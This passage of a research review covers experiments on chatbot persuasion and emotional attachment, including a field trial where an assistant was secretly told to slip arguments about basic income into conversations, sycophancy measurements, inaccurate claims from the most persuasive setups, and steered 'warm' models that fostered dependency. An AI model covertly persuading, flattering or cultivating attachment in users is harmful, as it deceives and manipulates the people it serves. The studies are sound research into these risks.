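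Participants gave their opinion on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Compared with the control group, the chatbot that argued "not far enough" moved them 0.96 points towards its side. The one that argued "too far" moved them only 0.38 points the other way. Even the chatbot with no assigned side moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

A few words in the system prompt changed the direction of the model's influence, but the model was better at arguing one side. When it argued "too far", it changed the subject and hedged more often, and it usually avoided the reasons given by people who disagreed. This may reflect a leaning in GPT-4o, or there may be fewer good arguments for that side. Participants rated both versions about equally persuasive, even though their effects differed.

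An AI judge found sycophancy in at least 87% of the conversations in every group. Participants found sycophantic conversations more agreeable and persuasive, but these conversations did not change their opinions more. This null result is tentative because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. If it holds up, making a chatbot more flattering could make people like it more without making it any better at changing their opinions.

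The experiment had no text version, so it can't show whether speech made GPT-4o more or less persuasive. The shift of 0.96 on a 0–10 scale equals 9.6 points out of 100, which is close to GPT-4o's effects in the text experiments, but the topic and instructions were different. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* also found that chatbots could persuade people in both text and audio. Voice evidently doesn't prevent persuasion, and it may affect how often and how long people talk to chatbots more than how much they are persuaded.

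### Whether the gains add up

An operator who wanted to persuade people would use every method at once. To estimate the effect, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of chatbot model, prompt, tuning and personalisation would work best. They then measured how far opinions had moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. To avoid overstating the effect, they made the predictions for each conversation with a statistical model fitted to other conversations.

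The most persuasive combinations had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points rather than 15.2. These combinations produced 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

A rough sum suggests that the gains mostly add up. The August version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points in the third experiment. To that, add 3.2 points for the March version's newer post-training, about 3.0 for using the facts-and-evidence prompt instead of the average prompt, 0.8 for the reward model and 0.4 for personalisation. The total is 16.0, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Each number has a margin of error, so the match is partly luck, but there is no sign that the methods cancel each other out.

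Most of that gain came from OpenAI's post-training and the prompt. An operator already using a well-tuned commercial model with a good prompt could perhaps gain another one or two points from the study's other methods. Newer models don't seem to be much more persuasive. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, models from late 2025 and 2026 moved opinions by about 13 points when prompted to use information. Those contests covered only ten issues and used no reward model, so they are only a rough guide to how much has changed.

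Several things could limit how persuasive chatbots become. A person who already rates a policy 90 out of 100 can move at most 10 points towards it. The supply of reliable facts is limited, as is people's willingness to read them. Some psychologists also argue that people are naturally vigilant about what others tell them. None of this shows where the limit is, and training chatbots on how real people respond over many conversations might produce strategies that no researcher thought to put in a prompt.

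### A month later

Changes that make a conversation more persuasive at the time may not make its effect last. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with GPT-4o to a 200-word persuasive message it had written. The conversation moved opinions by 8.8 points and the message by 6.1. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0, so the conversation had lost almost all of its advantage.

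The follow-up estimates are imprecise, so a difference of a point or two might remain. The researchers did not follow up participants from the second and third experiments, which tested the reward model and the newer GPT-4o, so the extra points from better tuning could fade as quickly as those from conversation did. If they do, an operator would have to keep talking to people to benefit from them.

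## Persuasion in ordinary use: a field experiment and audits of everyday conversations

Velez and colleagues built an assistant to find out how far an operator can persuade people who use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant could search the web and hold spoken conversations, and users could choose between the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences from it. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips, to get them used to the assistant. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

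In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For the 1,422 people in the stealth group, they secretly instructed the assistant in the system prompt to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. A second model checked the replies, and the software removed closing paragraphs that brought up basic income in a forced way.

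The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 people did too, but they also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The researchers chose basic income partly to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. American politicians rarely discuss it, so many voters have no firm opinion on it. It fits into conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

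Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from just below zero to 0.069), about a tenth as much as the open conversation did. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, so they used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.025. The result would be borderline on the more usual two-sided test. Weekly surveys, which included only one of the three questions about basic income, showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign that the effect grew over time.

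| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in attitude (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Rated as trying to persuade (standard deviations above control) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rated as biased (standard deviations above control) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

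The timing of the survey favoured the open conversation, because the researchers asked about basic income right after that conversation, while people in the stealth group might have last read about the subject weeks earlier. Politeness may also have inflated the result. But even if half of the 0.36 came from timing and politeness, the open conversation would still have had five times the effect seen in the stealth group.

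### From the average effect to the people reached

The average of 0.034 includes the 40% of the stealth group who never saw the assistant mention basic income. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to every participant's home page, including the control group's. Three weeks later, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

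Some mentions didn't argue the intended side. For example, when the assistant was supposed to oppose basic income, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. The researchers therefore counted how many people had at least one conversation in which it argued the side they had assigned. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised this share by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people is then:

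effect on people reached = average effect ÷ increase in share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

In a group of 100 people, 51 hear the argument. If the other 49 don't change their views, the 51 must move by an average of 0.07 to produce a group average of 0.034. The researchers estimate 0.068, with an interval from zero to 0.136. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected people only through conversations that made the argument. If weaker mentions also changed some minds, 0.07 is too high.

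### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

The 40% who never encountered the topic fit Simon's argument about attention. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the people the message did reach moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. If they had moved as far, the average for the whole stealth group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations, rather than 0.034.

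One likely reason is that the message was short. When the assistant raised basic income, the sentences that named it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The user was also thinking about something else. In the social media test, the researchers paid people to discuss the subject with an assistant that had hidden instructions to defend it. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on people reached in the basic income experiment. The two tests used different issues and comparison groups, but they suggest that hidden persuasion on an issue works better when the conversation is about that issue.

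The effects also seem to have faded between mentions. Velez and colleagues found an average effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had one within seven days. This analysis was post hoc, and people who talk about money on a particular day may differ from those who don't. The social media effect faded too. It was 0.03 nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, and no longer distinguishable from zero.

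If each mention has a small effect, people who see more mentions should be persuaded more. To test this, the researchers replayed participants' conversations from the first four weeks and predicted who would give the assistant the most openings. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. But people with more predicted openings were no more persuaded. A one-standard-deviation increase in predicted openings changed the effect by −0.003 (interval −0.045 to 0.038).

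Repetition might still help despite this result. The stealth group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations each, so the average effect was about 0.03 per conversation. The top third had only about one more conversation than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference of 0.03 between them. The result is evidence against a large benefit from one extra mention, but nobody in the experiment received the daily advocacy that a less cautious operator might try.

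### What users noticed

Even this restrained instruction made people less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend. The stealth group scored 0.113 standard deviations lower than the control group on each question, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale for the question about future use.

However, their behaviour didn't measurably change. They trusted the assistant about as much as other participants did and sent only four fewer messages each over the whole period (interval −14.5 to 6.5). But the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay, which may have hidden a decline in use.

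The researchers also used a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer. They took opening messages to which the assistant had replied by covertly bringing up basic income, and generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction. The reward model scored the original covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. When the new reply didn't mention basic income, the scores didn't differ significantly. If these scores reflect what real users prefer, a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings may unintentionally train it to avoid open political advocacy.

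### What could make the effect larger or smaller

Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on a polarising issue or in a prominent election. Basic income has unusually broad appeal, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Paying people for ten conversations a week and suggesting economic topics also gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than it would normally get.

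Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller. The researchers changed only the models' instructions, not their post-training. They told the assistant to be discreet and did not have it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information.

Post-training could plausibly increase the effect, but there is no direct evidence of how much. In the 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and tuning had about 1.7 times the average effect. The same proportional gain would raise 0.034 to about 0.06. That may be optimistic, because those combinations worked by packing facts into long replies, which is hard to do in two sentences about basic income at the end of an answer about tax returns. Raising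 the subject more often might help more, but users would be more likely to notice.

It's also unclear how well one policy question represents influence in general. Basic income may be an easy case for a single-issue campaign because related subjects come up relatively often. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Political topics are a small share of conversations on the large commercial platforms too. A company could instead slant its chatbot's answers on many subjects at once. That would give it many more chances to influence users, though the researchers point out that it would also give auditors more chances to detect the bias.

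The experiment provides little evidence about chatbots' influence over careers, health or relationships, because people who ask for personal advice raise the subject themselves. Someone who asks whether to leave a job wants an opinion, so the chatbot doesn't need to wait for an opening or hide its recommendation in a passing remark. The 40% who never encountered basic income have no real counterpart among people seeking such advice.

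The assistant also always argued against the participant's view, unless the participant started out neutral. In the petition experiments, chatbots increased signing mostly among people who already agreed with the cause. A hidden reminder to vote, shown only to one side's supporters, might work better than a hidden argument shown to its opponents, but the field experiment didn't test this.

### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

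A model can influence people without being told to argue. An early demonstration, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had people write a social media post with a writing assistant that favoured one side of an issue. These participants were more likely to take that side in the post than people without an assistant, and their answers to a later survey also differed. Even those who spent five minutes writing five sentences were affected, so hasty acceptance of suggestions can't explain the result. The paper introduced the term "latent persuasion" for this kind of influence.

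The researchers in that experiment chose the model's opinion, but commercial models may have leanings of their own. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found a strong left-wing lean in language models before the 2024 American presidential election. Biden supporters and neutral voters who read more strongly pro-Biden replies tended to move further towards Biden. This is only a correlation, and users' own messages partly determine the replies they get.

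Post-training seems to produce much of this lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked three base models and their conversation-tuned versions survey questions about American policy. The base models were mostly near the political centre. Tuning moved all three left, to around the average position of self-described strong Democrats. A developer can therefore change a chatbot's politics, deliberately or by accident, without changing the base model.

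A chatbot that leans one way in survey answers may not do so in conversation, and a persuasive style may not change anyone's mind. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied persuasive style in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They turned 40 Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things into questions for five chatbots. Language models played the users, with instructions to respond in 15 different ways, such as venting or arguing. The full audit covered 6,000 conversations, including some in which the researchers told the chatbots to persuade.

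Without that instruction, 7,654 of the 7,657 labelled chatbot replies contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The chatbots' most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. On mental health, 53.1% of chatbot replies used encouragement.

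These figures are less alarming than they sound, because giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, and it would be hard to write a helpful answer with no persuasive technique in it. Much of this would be rational persuasion in El-Sayed and colleagues' terms. An AI model also did the labelling, and because no real users took part, the audit can't show whether anyone changed their mind. When the researchers explicitly told the models to persuade, the style did change, and prompts for the user to reflect on the question fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7% of replies.

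*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how people's views changed after they discussed policy with a chatbot. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about proposals from a set of 65 on subjects such as tax, climate and the design of chatbots. The researchers asked participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and did not instruct the chatbot to persuade them. A control group talked about travel.

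About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On an 11-point scale, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 on AI policy. These averages ignore direction, so a move from 4 to 5 doesn't cancel out a move from 5 to 4. Some people also change their answers without being persuaded, so these figures can't be compared with the effects in survey experiments where a chatbot argues for one side.

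The researchers also examined whether the influence was good for people, using deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers survey them before and after. Across the 65 proposals, chatbot conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. Conversations about travel showed no such pattern.

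Hewitt and colleagues treat this as a tentative sign that the influence is healthy, but acknowledge that chatbots could produce similar changes for different reasons. One difference was that deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it essentially unchanged. The researchers suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than a room of strangers would, but did not test this.

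Aldahoul and colleagues found much less influence when they measured whether people moved towards the model's own position. They asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they picked models whose survey answers leaned clearly to one side. Some participants had a three-minute conversation with a model told to argue for that side, and others talked to the same model when it was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

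Without instructions to argue, the models' natural lean had no detectable effect on opinions (−0.2 percentage points), and the uncertainty interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. A short instruction to argue moved opinions 10.6 points further towards the model's side.

The results of the two experiments can both be right, because a balanced explanation of a tax proposal might persuade one person to support it and another to oppose it. Both would report a change of mind, but average opinion would stay the same. Models also often keep their leanings out of their answers. When Aldahoul and colleagues sent real users' political questions to five recent models, a panel of AI judges rated 64% to 80% of each model's replies as neutral.

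But in the voice experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues, GPT-4o pushed people in one direction even when it had no assigned side. The effect was larger among people who initially disagreed with the model's apparent leaning, so the model wasn't simply strengthening existing views. These conversations lasted about ten minutes rather than three, and the experiment covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. A consistent lean on a popular subject could matter if millions of people asked about it, but nobody has shown that such leans are common enough to move public opinion.

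### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people who would talk to a campaign's chatbot, and estimated the cost of each:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people persuaded

For chatbots, they used the effect of about 5% that remained after five weeks in their experiment on college fees. For video adverts, they assumed that only 1% of this effect would survive in the real world, which leaves 0.05%.

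| Method | Cost per person reached | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube video advert | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

"Unpaid" here means users received nothing, though the researchers paid for the adverts. Running the chatbot cost about $0.05 per conversation, so nearly all the money went on recruiting users.

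The estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. The $53 figure is based on 102 people who sent at least one message. Only 73 of them sent a second, and counting just those people raises the cost to about $73. The advert estimate uses a price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals gave for the 2024 election. Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, even if only 1% of their effect survived, adverts would cost about $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, less than any of the chatbot methods.

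The assumption that chatbots lose none of their effect outside the experiment matters even more. If they kept only 14% of it, the median expert estimate for adverts, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Chatbots probably do lose some of their effect, but how much is unknown. The researchers noticed that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. Hedrih (2026) adds in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that participants may have seen the chatbot as neutral because it was part of a scientific study.

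A campaign could also buy only a limited number of the cheapest conversations. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and, on the researchers' pessimistic assumption, win 21,000 votes.

The owner of a popular assistant has no such recruitment costs and can add a hidden instruction for almost nothing. If the one-point shift in hypothetical votes found by Velez and colleagues carried over to a real ballot, the owner of an assistant with a million voting users could gain about 10,000 votes. The interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true gain could be nothing or more than 30,000. The main risk for the company would be losing users and reputation if people found out. Velez and colleagues think independent auditors could discover such an instruction by regularly sending a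 chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

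## Month-long trials of emotional attachment

Velez and colleagues measured how eight weeks with a chatbot changed people's opinions, but did not measure whether they grew attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied attachment by making one model warmer or colder and having people talk to it for a month. The trial tests some of the predictions in the earlier paper on socioaffective alignment, also led by Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

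### Making one model warmer or colder

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers before choosing the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add at one of these layers:

steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0, the model behaves as usual. Above 0, it becomes more relationship-seeking: it jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had experiences, discloses things about itself and seems invested in the user. Below 0, it becomes colder and more formal. If a user is nervous about a job interview, a warm version might reply that it feels nervous for them too, while a cold one might just list ways to prepare.

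To find the vector, the researchers used nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. They did not change the underlying model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

A system prompt can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can undo it. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the prompted models' scores for relationship-seeking moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's moved by less than 0.25. Without such requests, prompts still worked reasonably well. One unit of λ raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, and prompts meant to have the same effect raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78.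 An operator who can only write a system prompt could therefore get much of this effect with some models.

The researchers also ran the steered model on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other abilities. Within the range of λ they used with participants, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of normal, so the trial separates the effects of tuning from those of new capabilities unusually well. However, sycophancy rose with warmth, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so people who preferred a warm version may have done so partly because it agreed with them.

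### The two trials

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. The researchers paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. They randomly assigned each person one of five settings of λ, from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether people discussed their own emotional lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the month.

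In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered another survey about a month later.

Before either trial, participants described their ideal AI assistant and said whether they found it acceptable for AI to express emotions or have relationships with people. The researchers used a statistical method to group participants by their answers, which produced "enthusiasts" (56%) and "sceptics" (44%). The main results held when the researchers adjusted for these groups.

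### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it again). People usually want what they like, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported every Friday by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

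After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the lead was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19, so roughly half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

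The table compares the warm and cold versions on several 100-point measures. Most scores are averages over the month, but the researchers asked about future companionship only at the beginning and end.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions (points) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot was likeable | +7.4 |
| Chatbot was engaging | +5.4 |
| Chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
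| Felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Saw the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Separation distress grew by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting began to separate from liking. The pattern is real but modest, and the growth in distress may have another explanation. Most of it came in the last week, when "finished this week" in the question meant that the conversations were over for good. On earlier Fridays, it had meant a break for the weekend. People may have been reacting to the end of the conversations rather than growing steadily more attached. This doesn't affect the 6-point difference between warm and cold versions, because everyone answered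 the same question on the same days.

The researchers also looked for the pattern in individuals and found that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder about each week's end. They call this a signal of dependency forming. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotions with a warm version instead of policy with a cold one. The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because the researchers classified people only by whether each trend went up or down. Someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counted as much as someone who had grown thoroughly bored.

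### Too much warmth

Liking, separation distress and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a difficult childhood may put people off in a similar way.

This limits how much more attachment companies could create just by making their chatbots warmer. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already behaved like Llama at λ = 0.27, about halfway from Llama's default to the peak. The table also compares warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so an operator starting from an ordinary chatbot would gain less.

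### Saying goodbye

People may say they are sad without feeling much, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Staying took time and earned nothing extra. About 44% stayed, and they had reported more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

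The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye after a single conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive. Within the main trial, moderately warm versions received the most goodbyes, but the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Some of them seem to have regretted it, since 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

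The behavioural evidence is therefore weaker than the survey evidence. It suggests that a month of conversation creates some attachment, but leaves unclear whether a warm chatbot creates more than a cold one.

### No gain in wellbeing

People grew attached to the warm chatbot without a clear benefit to their emotional or social health, which makes the attachment more worrying than if it had helped them. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Compared with cold versions, warm ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects.

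People felt better right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). The researchers suggest that discussing emotions was a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, because people who did it for a month ended up about as well as those who had only one conversation.

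A smaller trial also found little benefit from always-available company. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how 296 first-year students each spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. De Freitas notes that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could well matter, since a fellow student might become a friend or introduce you to some.

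### Memory made little difference

Kirk's earlier paper predicted that memory would deepen relationships with chatbots. Participants in the month-long trial clearly noticed whether the chatbot had memory, rating its recall of past conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by 3.0 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points).

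This is a stronger test than the five-day study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, which also found little benefit from personalisation. The effect may be weak because warmth creates an illusion of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

Warm versions also changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month, people who had talked to them rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious and have feelings. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the second rating a month later. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. None of the chatbots had been told to argue that AI is conscious, so the change came from their style and from repeated conversations.

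### Are chatbots becoming warmer because of tuning?

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They gave each model the same 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Newer models scored higher, by an average of 0.95 points per year of release (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20).

Models also became much more capable over those years, and the researchers' analysis included the release date but no measure of ability. The trend alone is therefore not enough to tell whether greater ability was the cause. A more capable model might, for example, be better at noticing when someone wants sympathy.

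The steering experiment makes tuning the more likely main cause of the trend. Increasing λ by one unit raised Llama's score by about as much as two and a half years of the trend, with little change in its abilities. This comparison is rough because a different model scored those replies, and the experiment shows only that a chatbot can become warmer without becoming more capable. A better test would compare several versions of the same base model, or check whether release date still predicts warmth among models with equal scores on general tests.

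Training on users' ratings could help explain the trend. In the trial, users rated warm versions 11 points higher for engagingness on the first day, but a month later the advantage had shrunk to just over a third of that. A company that trained its chatbot on first-day ratings could therefore make it warmer than regular users would choose.

### The OpenAI–MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, in which they had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

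Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of these four outcomes. This result comes from the revised paper and replaces the interpretation in the first version, published in March 2025.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonely, lonely people may have used it more, or a bad month may have caused both. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe these associations as small and note that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused the changes over the month.

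### Path dependence

The same trial did find that topics affected whom people wanted to talk to afterwards. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI and, separately, with a human. The table shows the share who said yes.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
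|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, interpret this as path dependence, in which earlier choices and experiences influence later ones. In their account, most people don't go looking for an AI confidant. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, mentions how upset they are and gets a kind reply. The experience is better than they expected, so next time they are more likely to turn to the chatbot and less likely to call a friend.

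The results for people who could discuss anything support this account, since nobody asked them to talk about their feelings and only about 10% of their conversations were mainly for emotional support. Some caution is warranted, though, because the groups differed before the first conversation, when 31.6% of the personal group would choose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Dropout may have caused it, since the researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. They adjusted for people's initial preferences, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

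The researchers also didn't check whether anyone called their friends less. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people would choose a human than AI. Path dependence implies that the change lasts, and testing that would require a follow-up some time after the daily conversations ended.

Among other measures, the paper proposes that regulators limit chatbots' memory of emotional conversations so that users become attached more slowly. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives little reason to expect this to help much.

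### Chosen and assigned support

Outside experiments, people who confide in a chatbot have usually chosen to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 1,951 people to test whether this choice matters. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% in each study preferred the AI, mostly because they expected it to be less judgemental. In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes with either another participant or an AI (GPT-4o in one study, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other), regardless of their preference.

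People who were given the AI they had chosen rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but did not find the conversation significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. How people rated the AI depended partly on whether they had wanted it. Its behaviour doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two groups, because another model that judged the transcripts found the replies equally empathetic in both.

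Talking to the AI made people more likely to choose an AI next time, whatever they had chosen at first. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI over a stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Talking to a person also drew people who had preferred AI back towards humans. If a pleasant five-minute chat with a stranger can do this, people are probably not locked into confiding in chatbots, at least early on.

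The immediate effect may also fade quickly. In the single-conversation trial by Kirk and colleagues, neither a warm chatbot nor an emotional topic significantly affected people's wish for AI companionship a month later. The trial compared AI conversations with each other rather than with human conversations, so it doesn't contradict the immediate effect, but it suggests that lasting changes need repeated conversations.

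### Word games against a companion

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing the New York Times games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Both groups earned bonuses for taking part on more days, and 155 people finished.

Four weeks after the payments ended, 62% of the games group said they had kept playing after the study, but only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting. At the time of the survey, 40% were still playing and 9% were still chatting. The games are an unusually tough comparison, since millions of people play them voluntarily. Even so, most people did not want to continue with a companion after three weeks of using one.

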